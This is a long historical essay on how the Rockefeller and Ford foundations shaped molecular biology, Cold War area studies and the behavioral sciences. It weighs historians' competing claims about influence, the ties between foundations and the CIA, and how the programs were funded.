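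Francis Crick, who worked out the structure of DNA with James Watson, later reviewed the history of molecular biology and of the term itself, paying particular attention to Astbury, Oswald Avery and Max Delbrück. The Rockefeller Foundation had supported Astbury and given Delbrück a fellowship. Avery, whose experiments in the 1940s indicated that genes are made of DNA, worked at the Rockefeller Institute, which was funded by the same family fortune but which Simon Flexner had run on the opposite principle to Weaver's.

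Rockefeller money made more difference to the instruments. Rheinberger explains that only a few laboratories could build or operate them in the 1930s and 1940s. Uppsala was strong in ultracentrifuges, Stockholm and New York in ultraviolet spectroscopy, and Cambridge and Caltech in the X-ray study of protein crystals. The RCA company's laboratories in New Jersey led in electron microscopy. Anyone who wanted to learn a technique had to travel to the machine and often work with people from another discipline, so a fellowship could matter as much as an equipment grant. The foundation paid for young Europeans to spend a year in leading laboratories and sponsored international workshops. Two of its officers in Paris, Wilbur Tisdale and Harry Miller, maintained contacts across Europe. The instruments did not become easy enough for others to use, or begin to spread widely, until the late 1950s.

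Many of the early leaders were emigrants, most of them driven out by the Nazis and their allies. The Rockefeller Foundation helped a number of refugee scientists settle, and Delbrück, a physicist from Berlin, went to Caltech with its support. Salvador Luria, a doctor from Turin who also became a leader of the new genetics, had a Guggenheim fellowship instead. Rockefeller support may have kept some refugees in research who would otherwise have left it, but it did not cause the migration that brought physicists, chemists and doctors from Europe to American and British laboratories.

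### Counting Nobel laureates

Weaver later counted 18 scientists who had won Nobel Prizes for work in molecular biology between 1954 and 1965, and found that 15 of them had received Rockefeller support, on average more than nineteen years before the prize. His admirers still repeat this figure. The average places the support between about 1935 and 1946, when most of the winners were presumably still early in their careers, which counters the objection that the foundation simply gave money to people who were already famous.

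The count is much weaker as evidence that the grants produced the discoveries. To interpret it, we need to know how many comparable scientists the foundation supported, meaning those an informed observer in the late 1930s would have thought equally promising. Suppose, as an invented example, that there were 180 such scientists, including the 18 who won. The table shows how the count looks depending on how many of the 180 the foundation supported.

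| Share of the 180 with Rockefeller support | Winners among supported scientists | Winners among the others |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 15 of 36 (42 percent) | 3 of 144 (2 percent) |
| 50 percent | 15 of 90 (17 percent) | 3 of 90 (3 percent) |
| 80 percent | 15 of 144 (10 percent) | 3 of 36 (8 percent) |
| 90 percent | 15 of 162 (9 percent) | 3 of 18 (17 percent) |

If the foundation supported a fifth of the comparable scientists, those it supported were 20 times as likely to win as the others. If it supported four-fifths, they were only 1.25 times as likely, and if it supported nine-tenths, they were less likely to win than the others. In general, if it supported a share *f*, the supported scientists' chance of winning was 5(1 − *f*)/*f* times the others' chance, whatever the size of the group. The two chances are equal when *f* is five-sixths, or 83 percent, which is the share of winners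 that Weaver found the foundation had supported.

Nobody seems to have measured *f*, but there are reasons to think it was high. Kohler notes that large private foundations were the most important patrons of academic science in the United States before the Second World War. Government and industry spent more, but mostly on research they designed and carried out themselves. The Rockefeller Foundation was the largest of these foundations, and it also gave fellowships and helped refugees, so a promising young scientist could easily have received some of its money. However, it had made only 39 project grants under Weaver's program by the end of 1934. If only project grants counted as support, *f* would be much lower, but some of the 15 might no longer count as supported either.

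The list of prizes also depends partly on judgments about which ones were for molecular biology. If a different list of 18 contained 13 supported winners instead of 15, the advantage in the 50 percent case would fall from five times to 2.6 times.

Other funders can make similar claims about the same people. Research Corporation's *Nobel Laureates* lists Delbrück, who won in 1969, because that foundation gave him an award in 1958 for work on a virus that infects bacteria. The Rockefeller Foundation can also count him because of his earlier fellowship. Both claims are true, but adding up such lists would count some laureates more than once. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Rockefeller's Medical Philanthropy Sprouts 61 Nobel Prizes* uses a broader tally and counts 47 laureates with ties to the family's philanthropy. That number is a better measure of how widely the money spread than of what it caused.

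Even a low value of *f* would mainly be evidence that Rockefeller officers, or the National Research Council committees that awarded many of the fellowships, were good at recognizing talent. An officer with perfect judgment could support every future winner without making any difference if all of them would have found money elsewhere.

### Abir-Am and her critics

In a 1982 article, Abir-Am examined the foundation's policy instead of its successes. She argued that the policy moved techniques from physics and chemistry into experimental biology through capable scientists who were also good administrators. She called this the "colonization" of biology by physics, and thought the foundation intended it to produce quick progress. The foundation was one of the steadiest sources of money between 1930 and 1960, but she did not think this meant it had played an important part in the discipline that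 emerged in the 1960s. She thought the discipline depended on particular combinations of knowledge and power from both physics and biology, which the foundation had not produced.

In 1984, four historians replied in *Social Studies of Science*, which had published her article. Robert Olby discussed Weaver's support for Astbury and Linus Pauling, and Ditta Bartels asked whether the policy had succeeded or failed. John Fuerst argued that physics had not only supplied techniques but also defined which problems molecular biologists would study. Edward Yoxen doubted that the transfer of techniques was central to the program. He thought the foundation had tried to select problems, methods and experimental systems and to coordinate the results, and that by funding molecular explanations it had changed what biologists accepted as an explanation.

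Abir-Am answered that Fuerst and Yoxen had confused the foundation's philosophy with its practice. Weaver and his colleagues may have believed that physics could explain life, but that did not mean they built this belief into each grant. She also rejected what she called sociological determinism, the idea that a funder's policy is enough to explain the rise of a discipline. García Deister (2011), in *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología*, finds this answer persuasive but incomplete, and notes that Abir-Am largely did not challenge the claim that the foundation had paid scientists to solve the fundamental problems of biology.

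Kohler offered a third interpretation in a later book, *Partners in Science* (1991). He thought Weaver cared less about solving particular problems than about helping people who worked across disciplines, and was building projects, schools and networks for them. This is close to Abir-Am's description of what the officers did, but without her emphasis on the power of physics.

The collaborations only partly support the idea of colonization. Abir-Am thought physical scientists tended to dominate biologists in these partnerships. In 1934 the physicist Leonard Ornstein, at Utrecht, and the microbiologist Albert Kluyver, at Delft, asked the foundation to support a joint biophysics group. Tisdale reported to Weaver the following July that the biologists had at first felt lost in Ornstein's laboratory and the physicists had been confused by the biology, but that they now worked together very well.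 Kluyver told Tisdale he had learned a great deal from Ornstein's constant checks on his light sources. The foundation supported the group until 1957.

At the University of Chicago, the chemist Thorfin Hogness led a project to measure vitamins and other biological substances by the light they absorb. It made poor progress when he had no biologist to work with, and a joint project at Harvard and MIT had the same difficulty. These cases support Abir-Am's view that the program moved techniques from one science to another. But they also suggest that a technique was of little use without a biologist who knew which questions to ask, and those biologists came from departments the foundation had not created.

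### A test case from Paris

García Deister tests the remaining claim, that the foundation paid scientists to solve fundamental problems it had identified, on one of the discipline's most famous results. In 1961 François Jacob and Jacques Monod, at the Pasteur Institute in Paris, explained how a bacterium turns genes on and off. *E. coli* can digest the sugar lactose, but it doesn't need the enzymes for this when there is no lactose. Jacob and Monod proposed that one gene codes for a protein, called a repressor, that attaches near the enzyme genes and blocks them when lactose is absent. When lactose appears, it inactivates the repressor and the cell starts to make the enzymes. They called the group of genes that the cell switches on and off together an operon. Jacob and Monod shared the 1965 Nobel Prize with their colleague André Lwoff.

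Jacob and Monod arrived at the problem of how genes are controlled only during the 1950s, when they began to suspect that their separate results were two examples of the same process. Jacob had been studying viruses that lie dormant inside bacteria, and Monod had been studying how bacteria start to make an enzyme when they meet a new food. They worked on different floors and talked in the corridors. Historians often describe their work as the solution to a fundamental problem, the control of genes, and some have listed that problem among those the Rockefeller program set out to solve. In 1945 Pauling and the geneticist George Beadle asked the foundation to support a fifteen-year, $6 million plan to attack the central problems of biology, but Pauling's list of great problems did not include the control of genes.

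The foundation did help the Paris group, supplying equipment in the mid-1950s when Monod became head of a new department. French institutions did not regard studying biology separately from medicine as a priority, so American money was especially welcome to scientists who wanted to do so. The ideas came from local work and from a steady exchange of people and methods with Harvard, Berkeley, Caltech and other American laboratories. García Deister concludes that critics who reject the foundation's central role must also give up the picture of molecular biology as a series of answers to problems set in advance.

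This argument is strong for the operon, but it does not extend easily to proteins. Weaver thought proteins were involved in almost every process of life, Pauling's plan gave them a central place, and the foundation had been supporting Pauling and Astbury since the 1930s. On proteins, officers and scientists did agree on a problem early and keep at it for years. The Paris case also does not show that the foundation judged badly. If scientists often discover their best problem halfway through other work, paying for equipment and travel was sensible. It does mean that Weaver deserves credit for backing able people, but little for foreseeing what they would find.

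### Science and social control

In *Biopower*, Lily Kay (2001) made a different charge, that Weaver's program was designed to apply the life sciences, including psychology, to social control. The title is the philosopher Michel Foucault's term for the management of human bodies and populations. On Kay's account, Weaver believed that controlling nature required understanding it at the level of atoms and molecules, because such knowledge made prediction possible, so he supported both genetics and biochemistry and tried to make them molecular.

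The program's early documents contain evidence for this. The most striking example is Weaver's 1934 report, which raised the question of breeding "superior men". According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, his November 1933 paper "The Science of Man" disputed the idea that the human being as a "conceiving, child-bearing, thinking, behaving, growing and finally dying organism" was largely beyond rational analysis. Kohler, who is much more sympathetic to Weaver, also finds an idealistic vision of a well-managed society behind Weaver's role. An April 1933 agenda for the trustees included promoting "procedures in the rationalization of life".

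But the spending fits the charge less well. In the mid-1920s another Rockefeller officer, Edwin Embree, had started a program in "human biology" that included human genetics, racial biology and physical anthropology. That program was much closer to a science of social control than anything Weaver paid for, and the foundation closed it after the 1928 reorganization. Kohler attributes the closure mainly to the controversy over its subjects and to Fosdick's opposition to programs organized around a single problem, so the closure isn't evidence that anyone had rejected eugenics. Mason then cut psychology from Weaver's plan, and the grants that followed paid mainly for chemistry, physiology and instruments.

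Like Weaver's admirers, Kay believes the program was powerful enough to shape a science, although she thinks it did so for disturbing reasons. Abir-Am disputes that it had such power. If the foundation mostly supplied tools and opportunities to scientists who then chose their own problems, as the Paris case suggests, its officers' social ambitions had limited influence on the results. Those ambitions still matter for judging the officers and for explaining why the trustees approved the money.

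### Who paid for the institutes

In the decade after the war, the important groups outside the United States worked in quite different settings. Max Perutz and John Kendrew ran a unit in Cambridge for Britain's Medical Research Council, a government body. Monod and Lwoff were at the Pasteur Institute, Jean Brachet had a group in Brussels, and Jean Weigle's electron microscopy unit was in Geneva. Bruno Strasser and Soraya de Chadarevian, historians of the Geneva and Cambridge groups respectively, call this arrangement "glocal" because each group relied on its own equipment, organisms and skills but gained from exchanges with the others. Two or three people from different countries often made the important discoveries together, as the American biologist Watson and the British physicist Crick did in Cambridge.

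Around 1960 European governments began to plan for molecular biology. According to Rheinberger, all the major European countries founded institutes for it as part of national science plans. Governments were worried about American leadership and weaknesses in their own universities. In France, Charles de Gaulle's government set up a research agency soon after he returned to power in 1958, and Monod and his colleagues advised it on molecular biology. Delbrück took the lead in Germany. A European organization and later a European laboratory followed, but the historian John Krige thinks governments wanted to strengthen their national programs first. In the United States, Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei deciphered the first words of the genetic code in 1961 at the National Institutes of Health, a government agency.

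Governments therefore paid for most of the institutes and permanent posts that made molecular biology a discipline, so in that respect the foundation did not found it. It did help to train and support some of the scientists who advised those governments, including Delbrück, and so played an indirect part in what followed. By then, however, the scientists had their own reputations and the governments had their own reasons to fund the field.

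The evidence that the foundation steered research is much better. Even Abir-Am, the foundation's most persistent critic, accepts that it accelerated the life sciences' turn toward molecules.

How much the program accelerated that turn is uncertain. Postwar federal money would probably have reached biochemistry and genetics without Weaver. If so, the program could have brought the work forward by at most about fifteen years, from the late 1940s to the early 1930s, and probably by less, since some of its scientists would have found other patrons. That limit would be too low if, without the program, government agencies would have found few people trained in both physics and biology, because Rockefeller grants and fellowships had trained many of those who existed.

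## Ford and area studies: building a field for foreign policy

Area studies is the combined study of the language, history, politics, economy and culture of one region, such as the Soviet Union, East Asia or Latin America. Szanton (2002), in *The Politics of Knowledge*, adds that its scholars differ from ordinary political scientists and economists because they do research in the region, in the local language, and test general theories against what they find there.

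Weaver's biology program could draw on laboratories and departments that universities already paid for. The foundations that built area studies had far fewer people to work with, and they built the field mainly for foreign policy reasons. Rockefeller and the Carnegie Corporation paid for the first centers after the Second World War. Ford then spent much more and made area studies a normal part of large American universities.

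### Hardly anyone to hire

By 1940 American universities had awarded no more than 60 doctorates on the non-Western world, most of them on antiquity. In 1949 the Social Science Research Council, which organizes research across the social sciences, called a meeting of everyone in universities, government, foundations, the professions and journalism who had expert knowledge of any country in South or Southeast Asia, and found 50 people. In March 1946, when Winston Churchill spoke of an Iron Curtain across Europe, the US government employed about two dozen experts on the Soviet Union, according to the historian David Engerman's *How Philip Mosely helped Soviet Studies moderate American policy*. Two years later the new Central Intelligence Agency had 38 Soviet analysts, only 12 of whom spoke any Russian.

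During the war, many of the few existing specialists worked as analysts for the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the CIA's predecessor. The army used universities to train specialists quickly and adapted language courses that the American Council of Learned Societies had developed with Rockefeller money. Rockefeller projects also supplied textbooks and dictionaries for languages such as Burmese, Persian and Tibetan, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. In 1944, the foundation brought its officers together with university scholars, Carnegie representatives and men from the military programs to discuss what could continue in peacetime.

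Liberal and conservative leaders of universities and foundations saw the Soviet Union and China as threats and expected the new states of Africa and Asia to choose sides. They wanted economists and political scientists who could design programs to encourage capitalist development and democracy abroad. But some foundation staff and academics doubted that methods drawn from Europe and the United States would work in very different societies, and argued that the country also needed people who understood those societies' religion, values and social organization. As a result, historians, anthropologists and literary scholars joined a program with a political purpose. Charles Fahs, of Rockefeller's humanities division, wrote in 1954 that the country had to pursue "cultural enrichment" and better foreign policy at the same time.

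### The Russian centers at Columbia and Harvard

Columbia University opened its Russian Institute in September 1946 with Rockefeller support. Its first director was Geroid Robinson, a Columbia historian of Russia who had led the Soviet division of the OSS. Chen's thesis *To Make World Culture Our Own* (2020), which draws on the foundation's and university's papers, reports that the founders chose their staff as much for service in the OSS and the State Department as for knowledge of Russia. The first students were war veterans. They split their courses between the institute, which gave a certificate in the region, and Columbia's new School of International Affairs, which awarded the degree. The planners wanted graduates to apply their training to diplomacy and international business, and the program prepared them to enter government service quickly.

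Robinson also had his own political purpose. He complained in 1949 that the United States was facing that year's crisis with "the military equipment of 1950 and the ideological equipment of 1775". He thought Americans had trouble dealing with the Soviets partly because they could not say what they themselves stood for.

The Carnegie Corporation gave Harvard $740,000 to establish its Russian Research Center in 1947. As director, Harvard chose Clyde Kluckhohn, an anthropologist known for his work on the Navajo who had studied Japanese morale for the government during the war. He was not a Russia specialist, but Harvard wanted his experience in applying anthropology and psychology to a foreign society, which the center's backers hoped to do with the Soviet Union. Columbia, by contrast, chose a leader for his knowledge of the region. Both men had done wartime government research, so the foundations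 were relying on a small network formed during the war.

Rockefeller spent over $8 million on area studies between 1946 and 1954. It funded programs in the United States, including Slavic studies at Stanford, Far Eastern studies at the University of Washington and Near Eastern studies at Princeton, and programs abroad, such as Latin American studies at the Colegio de México. Its humanities and social sciences divisions ran the work together and looked for scholars who knew both a discipline and a region, a rare combination at the time.

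The officers worried most that the new programs would be shallow. Joseph Willits, who directed the social sciences division, warned in 1944 that teaching without research would produce "spot information and travelogue reporting". He therefore insisted on research, and Rockefeller and Carnegie worked with the universities that already had the strongest staff. This resembled Wickliffe Rose's policy of making the peaks higher, although Rose would not have chosen the universities' subject for them.

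### Ford starts with students

Ford began by funding individuals rather than centers. In 1950 it set up the Foreign Area Fellowship Program, the first large national competition for training in area studies. Fellows could receive support for two years of language and interdisciplinary training, then two years of research abroad and dissertation writing. The program made its first awards in 1951 and had supported about 2,050 doctoral students by 1972. Ford spent $35 million on fellowships over two and a half decades, according to Philanthropy Roundtable. Some of that went to established scholars, so the average per doctoral student was at most about $17,000.

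An open competition could work in such a new subject because Ford was looking for graduate students willing to become specialists, and there were many more of those than existing experts. Ford's staff did not have to find each fellow through their own contacts, as Weaver had found his chemists and physicists.

As these students finished their degrees, Ford turned to the universities that might employ them. In 1960 it gave $5.6 million to Harvard, $5.5 million to Columbia and $4 million to the University of California. Time's *Education* column reported that the money would endow professorships, pay for research and put "crash programs on a permanent basis". It added that the United States had produced one doctorate in Chinese the previous year. In 1961 Ford allocated another $21 million to Indiana, Northwestern, Michigan, Notre Dame, Yale, Princeton, Washington and other universities. Training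 students first mattered because universities that received money for posts in 1950 would have had almost nobody to appoint.

Ford's often-cited $270 million for area studies between 1951 and 1966 probably covers a broad program in international studies, in which the area centers took somewhat less than half. Szanton gives the figure as the total for training, research and "related programs", and puts Ford's direct grants to establish centers at about $120 million, shared by some 15 universities. The historian Bruce Cumings, in *Boundary Displacement*, describes the same sum as grants to 34 universities for area and language studies between 1953 and 1966, which conflicts with Szanton's account of where the money went. Subtracting the $120 million for centers and the $35 million for fellowships leaves at least $115 million for other purposes. The Ford Foundation's *1965 annual report* suggests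 that some of this went to international legal studies, linguistics and other international research, which Ford funded through the same International Training and Research program as area studies. The $270 million does not appear to include the separate sums Ford spent on the behavioral sciences and arms control.

In Chinese studies, Ford was partly repairing damage the government had done. During the Korean War and the McCarthy years, the FBI followed scholars, checked their credit records and questioned their students, and it seems to have been particularly interested in those who studied East Asia. In the late 1950s Ford decided to put at least $30 million into the field, both to revive it and to train new observers of China. It copied the approach Carnegie and Rockefeller had used for Soviet studies.

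### One center's accounts

In 1967 Ford awarded almost $2.5 million to Harvard's East Asian Research Center, directed by the historian John King Fairbank. The Harvard Crimson reported that this was more than the center had received from all sources in its first ten years.

| Part of the 1967 grant | Amount |
|---|---|
| Chinese studies, over five years | $1.5 million |
| Research on contemporary Japan | $800,000 |
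| Korean studies | $100,000 |

The center's income in its first ten years had therefore averaged less than $250,000 a year. The Chinese part of the grant alone came to $300,000 a year if spread evenly over five years. Fairbank said that until then the center had done very little research on Japan and Korea, so the grant also determined which countries it could study.

After a jump of that size, a center that has hired researchers on five-year money must replace the money when the grant ends or lose the people. The Harvard grant reduced this risk by setting aside some of the funds for new professorships, whose endowments keep paying salaries, and for library materials, which cost much less to keep than researchers. The research projects and visiting scholars still depended on money that would run out.

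Most of the centers that Ford and the others supported were also organized in a way that universities could accept. In the 1940s and 1950s, many supporters of area studies expected separate departments to train the specialists. But colleagues in other departments looked down on departments that had no discipline of their own, and those that survived often shrank. Centers did much better. They organized lectures, conferences, language courses and research projects, and drew staff from every department. They rarely granted degrees, so they did not compete with departments for students.

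The drawback was that centers had to depend on the disciplines. At Berkeley, the ordinary departments and professional schools had granted over 90 percent of the advanced degrees on Southeast Asia since 1946. Lauriston Sharp, an anthropologist who founded Cornell's Southeast Asia center in 1950, hoped it would be a model for reorganizing the whole university around topics instead of departments, but Cornell kept its departments and created many more centers alongside them.

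This dependence became a serious weakness in economics. Economists had been important in area studies when development was a fashionable subject, but economics later turned to formal models and almost completely stopped producing area specialists. Foundation grants to centers could not change economics departments' hiring criteria.

### The federal government and Ford's exit

Congress responded to the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 by passing the National Defense Education Act in 1958. Title VI of the act began federal grants to university centers for foreign languages and area studies. The grants cover part of a center's costs, mainly for administration, language teaching and public outreach. In a chapter of Szanton's volume, Paul Drake and Lisa Hilbink cite Gilbert Merkx, who edited a journal of Latin American studies, as saying that Congress argued less about the Cold War than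 about whether the federal government should fund higher education at all. Conservatives feared that the act would lead to much more federal aid, while supporters of such aid could use the word "defense" in the title to get the act passed.

Title VI complemented Ford's grants for research and professorships. In 1966 Congress went further and passed the International Education Act, which authorized grants to universities for international studies, but Congress never voted any money for the act.

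Meanwhile, Ford was winding down its large grants to universities as its new president, Bundy, turned it toward racial equality. Many people at the universities had expected the new act to fund the centers. A handoff that depends on a law can fail if the legislature doesn't appropriate the money, and by then the first funder may have made other plans.

The withdrawal was only partial. In 1972 Ford passed the fellowship competition to joint committees of the Social Science Research Council and the American Council of Learned Societies but remained its main funder. Over the next 30 years the two councils awarded nearly 3,000 more dissertation fellowships and, with help from other foundations, 2,800 grants for later research. These awards supported individual scholars and did little to cover the centers' running costs. In the late 1970s the area studies associations told the President's Commission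 on Foreign Language and International Studies that the centers needed more federal money.

*Beyond Growth* (Lambert, Barber and colleagues, 1984) is the best survey of what followed. The Defense Department commissioned it from the Association of American Universities after Congress asked for an assessment. The team visited 20 universities, met more than 50 center directors and 300 faculty members, and examined over 7,000 publications. They concluded that rapid growth was over and that parts of the field were in danger of serious decline.

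The team was most worried about the least commonly taught languages. Few students enrolled in them, and a university short of money could save by dropping one. Because each university decided by itself, all of them might drop the same language at about the same time, and it would no longer be taught anywhere in the country, without anyone having chosen this. The team wanted partial endowments for posts in these languages. It also found that universities were training few social scientists with expertise in a region and not replacing some who retired.

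Universities stood to gain from the report's recommendation to spend more on them. Its account of the risk to the languages is still persuasive, because that risk follows from small enrollments and separate budgets. It is harder to say how much of the decline came from Ford's withdrawal, since universities were generally short of money by then and scholars in some disciplines had lost interest in foreign regions for other reasons.

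The centers mostly survived. Title VI supported 76 of them in the early 1980s and about 125 by 2002. Mellon, Luce, Tinker and other private foundations also helped, though they often supported work on particular countries or regions.

### Did the intelligence agencies shape the field?

In 1964 Bundy, then President Johnson's national security adviser, said that the first great center of area studies had been in the OSS. He hoped there would always be "a high measure of interpenetration" between universities with area programs and the government's information-gathering agencies. Cumings opens his article with this quotation and argues that the interpenetration went much further than most scholars have admitted. In his view, the state and the foundations set the boundaries of the field before most scholars entered it, though he says he does not want to blame individuals or allege a conspiracy.

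His best-documented case involves Ford and Philip Mosely, an OSS veteran who ran Columbia's Russian center for many years and sat on several of Ford's boards and committees. In May 1953 Ford's Board on Overseas Training and Research approved a plan for studies of foreign countries. A few days later Paul Langer, who was helping to plan them, wrote to Mosely that the first step was to consult Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA. He listed points to settle, including how to present the projects to the agency, whether to give it the names of scholars under consideration, and how far Ford should answer to the government for their "political reliability". According to another memorandum, the contact was "merely to keep interested government agencies informed".

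Later that year Ford held a conference on fellowships in Soviet and Slavic studies. Dulles and several CIA officials attended alongside leading academics. The participants discussed loyalty checks and suggested refusing fellowships to supporters of parties "inimical to the best interests of the United States". They had the Communist Party in mind, but Cumings points out that the wording could also have covered supporters of Henry Wallace, a former vice president who ran for president from the left in 1948. In 1955 a CIA officer asked Mosely to schedule recruitment interviews with students at the Russian Institute, as he had the year before, and Mosely agreed.

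These documents show that Ford's staff told the CIA about research they planned to fund and considered the politics of the people who might do it, but not that the agency rejected a project or dictated a conclusion. Mosely's papers are incomplete, and Harvard kept its own papers from the period closed for fifty years, so the lack of such evidence is only weak evidence that the agency did neither. Cumings found nothing in the memoranda to show that the political scientists Lucian Pye and Dankwart Rustow, whom Langer recommended for country studies, knew they were under consideration.

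The security agencies also influenced who could work in the field. Cumings writes, with what he admits is slight exaggeration, that scholars of potential enemy countries had to either consult for the government or risk an FBI investigation. George Taylor, who directed the Russian and Far Eastern center at the University of Washington, invited an FBI agent to a conference in 1955 and offered to summarize it for the bureau. Two Koreans who had worked at the university told Cumings that Taylor had reported them to the FBI for belonging to a group critical of South Korea's president, and that they lost their jobs. These are recollections, though Cumings obtained them separately. If they are accurate, Taylor's reports narrowed the range of opinion in Korean studies without anyone having to interfere with books.

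Defenders of the field accept that the Cold War explains much of the early money. Szanton calls it "the major impetus" for the first investments, but argues that scholars in the universities and on the two councils' committees took back control within a few years and moved toward history, literature and other subjects far from policy. Reuben Frodin, a senior Ford official, used to complain about yet another study of Pushkin, but he fought to keep the grants coming. Szanton calls the charge that the field was subservient to American policy "grossly inaccurate" for at least the 40 years before he wrote. He worked for many years at Ford and the Social Science Research Council, so he was defending institutions he had helped to run.

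In *The ironies of the Iron Curtain*, Engerman reaches a similar conclusion from the archives. He writes that the Cold War enlarged the study of Slavic languages and literature as well as politics, and that scholars from the humanities soon dominated many of the field's main organizations. The expansion also brought in people with past and present ties to radical politics. Cumings sees Mosely as a link between the universities and the CIA, while Engerman argues that Mosely helped Soviet studies to moderate American policy. Both may be right. An adviser with a security clearance is better placed than an outsider to argue against a mistaken policy, but he does so in private, where students and colleagues cannot judge what he said.

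Project Camelot is the best-known example of resistance. In 1964 the US Army paid the Special Operations Research Office at American University to recruit area scholars to gather information useful for fighting insurgencies. (Mosely had done a project for the same office in 1958.) A Norwegian sociologist working in Chile received an invitation and told his Chilean colleagues what the project was for. Chile's president raised the matter with the State Department, Congress debated it, and the government canceled the project worldwide.

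The later actions of American scholars are better evidence of their views than one Norwegian's refusal. Latin Americanists feared that people in the region would take them for agents, which would make their research impossible, so they had a professional as well as a moral reason to keep their distance. They criticized American policy toward Cuba, Brazil, Central America and especially Chile, and their association became known for attacking it often. Many specialists on Southeast Asia opposed the Vietnam War, and specialists on South Asia protested when Washington leaned toward Pakistan in its 1971 war with India. Drake and Hilbink quote the judgment that Title VI led to "a democratization of foreign area intelligence" that fueled opposition to the policies the law had been meant to serve.

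The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Cumings agrees that scholars in the early institutes could do honest and independent work, and says the secret ties compromised the integrity of the institutes themselves. Szanton's claim about independence covers the period from about 1960, while most of Cumings's documents date from before that. On this evidence, the government had a great deal of influence over which regions received money, some over who could study them, and much less over what the scholars concluded.

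Latin America is the best example of the first kind of influence. The two councils founded a joint committee on the region in 1942 and disbanded it in 1947, when policymakers saw no threat there and assumed that plenty of people knew Spanish. They revived it in 1959, the year of the Cuban Revolution, and by 1989 it had paid for 488 dissertations. Funding prompted by the revolution helped create one of the most critical groups in the field.

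The way the foundations gave their money probably helped the scholars become independent. Ford funded universities, which gave their professors permanent posts in ordinary departments, and after 1972 committees of scholars chose the fellows. By then federal and other private money was also available, so a critic of the government did not depend on a single funder. The Defense Department got less direct use from the field than it might have wanted. In 1984 Lambert and colleagues told the department that its language programs and those of the universities had run on "totally different tracks" since the Second World War.

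Independence from the government did not guarantee good forecasts. According to Chen's summary, Engerman's later book on the American experts, *Know Your Enemy*, emphasizes that virtually none of them predicted the fall of the Soviet Union. Most of the scholars who resisted cooperating with the government after the 1960s were hopeful about the Soviet system, while the older anticommunists, whose politics were closer to Washington's, had seen its fragility more clearly.

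### Posts, libraries and languages

The specialists were the most lasting result of the funding. By the 1970s more than 150 organized Latin American programs taught students in the United States, and a 1985 Library of Congress directory identified some 5,000 professionals who specialized in the region. Most area specialists held posts in departments of history, anthropology, political science or literature, which kept paying them after the grants ended. They could also train successors, though their departments had to agree to hire them.

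Libraries and endowments also survived well. In the late 1990s, the endowment of the University of Pennsylvania's program on South Asia yielded about 70 percent as much as its Title VI grant, according to *Area Studies in the Age of Globalization*. Books from South Asia made up 12 percent of the main library system's holdings. The larger centers for other regions had been similarly successful at raising money and building up assets.

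Language teaching was more fragile because it needs a paid teacher every year, even when few students enroll. The foundations' contribution to journals and associations is harder to isolate because some of these began before the large grants. American scholars took over a British journal of Slavic studies after the bombing of London in 1940, and the forerunner of the Association for Asian Studies dates from 1943. The two councils' joint committees, which had brought together scholars from many disciplines and universities, closed in 1997, when the councils reorganized around global themes.

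The government also wanted experts on foreign regions, so it is hard to know what would have happened without the foundations. The United States had so few experts on its main rival that it would surely have trained some anyway, and Congress began to pay for centers in 1958. But the foundations' money came at least a decade earlier, and a program that the government designed from the start might have taught languages to officials and left out most of the history and literature. Other countries offer a rough comparison. European universities' centers for foreign regions mostly studied former colonies, and Japanese and Australian universities concentrated on their neighbors. Only the United States had many universities that each covered several regions. But no other Western country had a comparable world role after 1945, so Ford's funding cannot explain the whole difference.

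Federal support for area studies began as a response to Sputnik and has never been secure. *The Cold War, Post-Cold War, and the Academy* (Cooley and Gavrilis 2018) cites the political scientist Charles King's judgment that the money had dried up except for the few who worked on subjects the defense establishment cared about. In Foreign Exchanges' *The Decline and Fall of Area Studies*, a scholar recalls that a federal language fellowship paid for their second year of Arab studies at Georgetown, but is unsure whether the program still exists.

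## Ford's Behavioral Sciences Program and the Stanford center

While Ford was training specialists on foreign regions, it was also trying to turn the study of human behavior into a science with general laws, like physics. Its Behavioral Sciences Program ran from 1951 to 1957 and mostly supported psychologists and sociologists who worked with surveys, statistics and mathematics. The program popularized the name "behavioral sciences" and paid for a center near Stanford University. The name and the center survive, but the program's director thought several of its main projects had failed.

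### The Gaither study

Henry Ford's death in 1947 left the Ford Foundation with 90 percent of the Ford Motor Company's stock. In the fall of 1948 Karl Compton, a trustee and the president of MIT, recommended that H. Rowan Gaither plan how to use the money. Gaither was a lawyer who had been Compton's assistant at MIT's wartime radar laboratory and now chaired the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. Compton also suggested Donald Marquis, a University of Michigan psychologist whom he had already recruited to run a military committee on social research. Gaither chose Marquis and five other academics for his study committee.

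They met four times, for three days each, between late 1948 and May 1949. Notes from the second meeting record a "strong and virtually universal feeling" that Ford should work in the social sciences. Members expected Congress to leave these subjects out of the planned National Science Foundation, and a report they commissioned confirmed their expectation that the subjects were badly short of money. They also thought the Cold War made the work urgent. William McPeak, a former journalist on Gaither's staff, also argued in a memo that the problems were "so stubborn and so touchy" that few other funders would compete with Ford.

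Gaither and his staff then widened the plan. The Ford Foundation's *Gaither Report* (1949), made public in the fall of 1950, set out five program areas. Four concerned peace, democracy, the economy and education. The fifth, "Individual Behavior and Human Relations", would supply the others with basic research. The archives contain no explanation for widening the plan, but the foundation had turned out to be much richer than the committee had assumed.

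McPeak presented the fifth area to the trustees in February 1950, and they approved it. He told them that Rockefeller might halve its support for social science and that Carnegie would fund only applied research. He wanted their approval, so he had a reason to make the area look neglected. The historian Jefferson Pooley (2016), in *A “Not Particularly Felicitous” Phrase*, calls the claim about Carnegie dubious, because Carnegie was then funding the sociologist Talcott Parsons's work on a general theory of society.

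### A new name for social science

From the beginning, Gaither's committee disliked the term "social science", partly because conservatives in Congress kept confusing it with social reform and even socialism. Marquis also thought that much of the traditional work was common sense and speculative philosophy with only "some science", and he wanted a name that marked a break from it. The staff tried "human relations", "social relations" and longer combinations. Marquis's report of January 1950 contains the first recorded use of "behavioral sciences" at Ford. A month later McPeak asked the trustees to accept the phrase and promised not to use any more technical terms.

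Some of Ford's grantees later believed that the foundation had invented the phrase, but Pooley found earlier uses. Arthur Bentley, a retired political scientist, used it in a 1935 book that social scientists ignored. Clark Hull, a psychologist at Yale, was using it by 1940 for the mathematical science of behavior he hoped to build. Marquis had belonged to Hull's circle and was a friend of James Grier Miller, a psychologist at the University of Chicago who proposed an "Institute of the Behavioral Sciences" in December 1949 and later claimed to have coined the term. Pooley thinks Marquis probably brought the phrase from Yale but cannot prove it.

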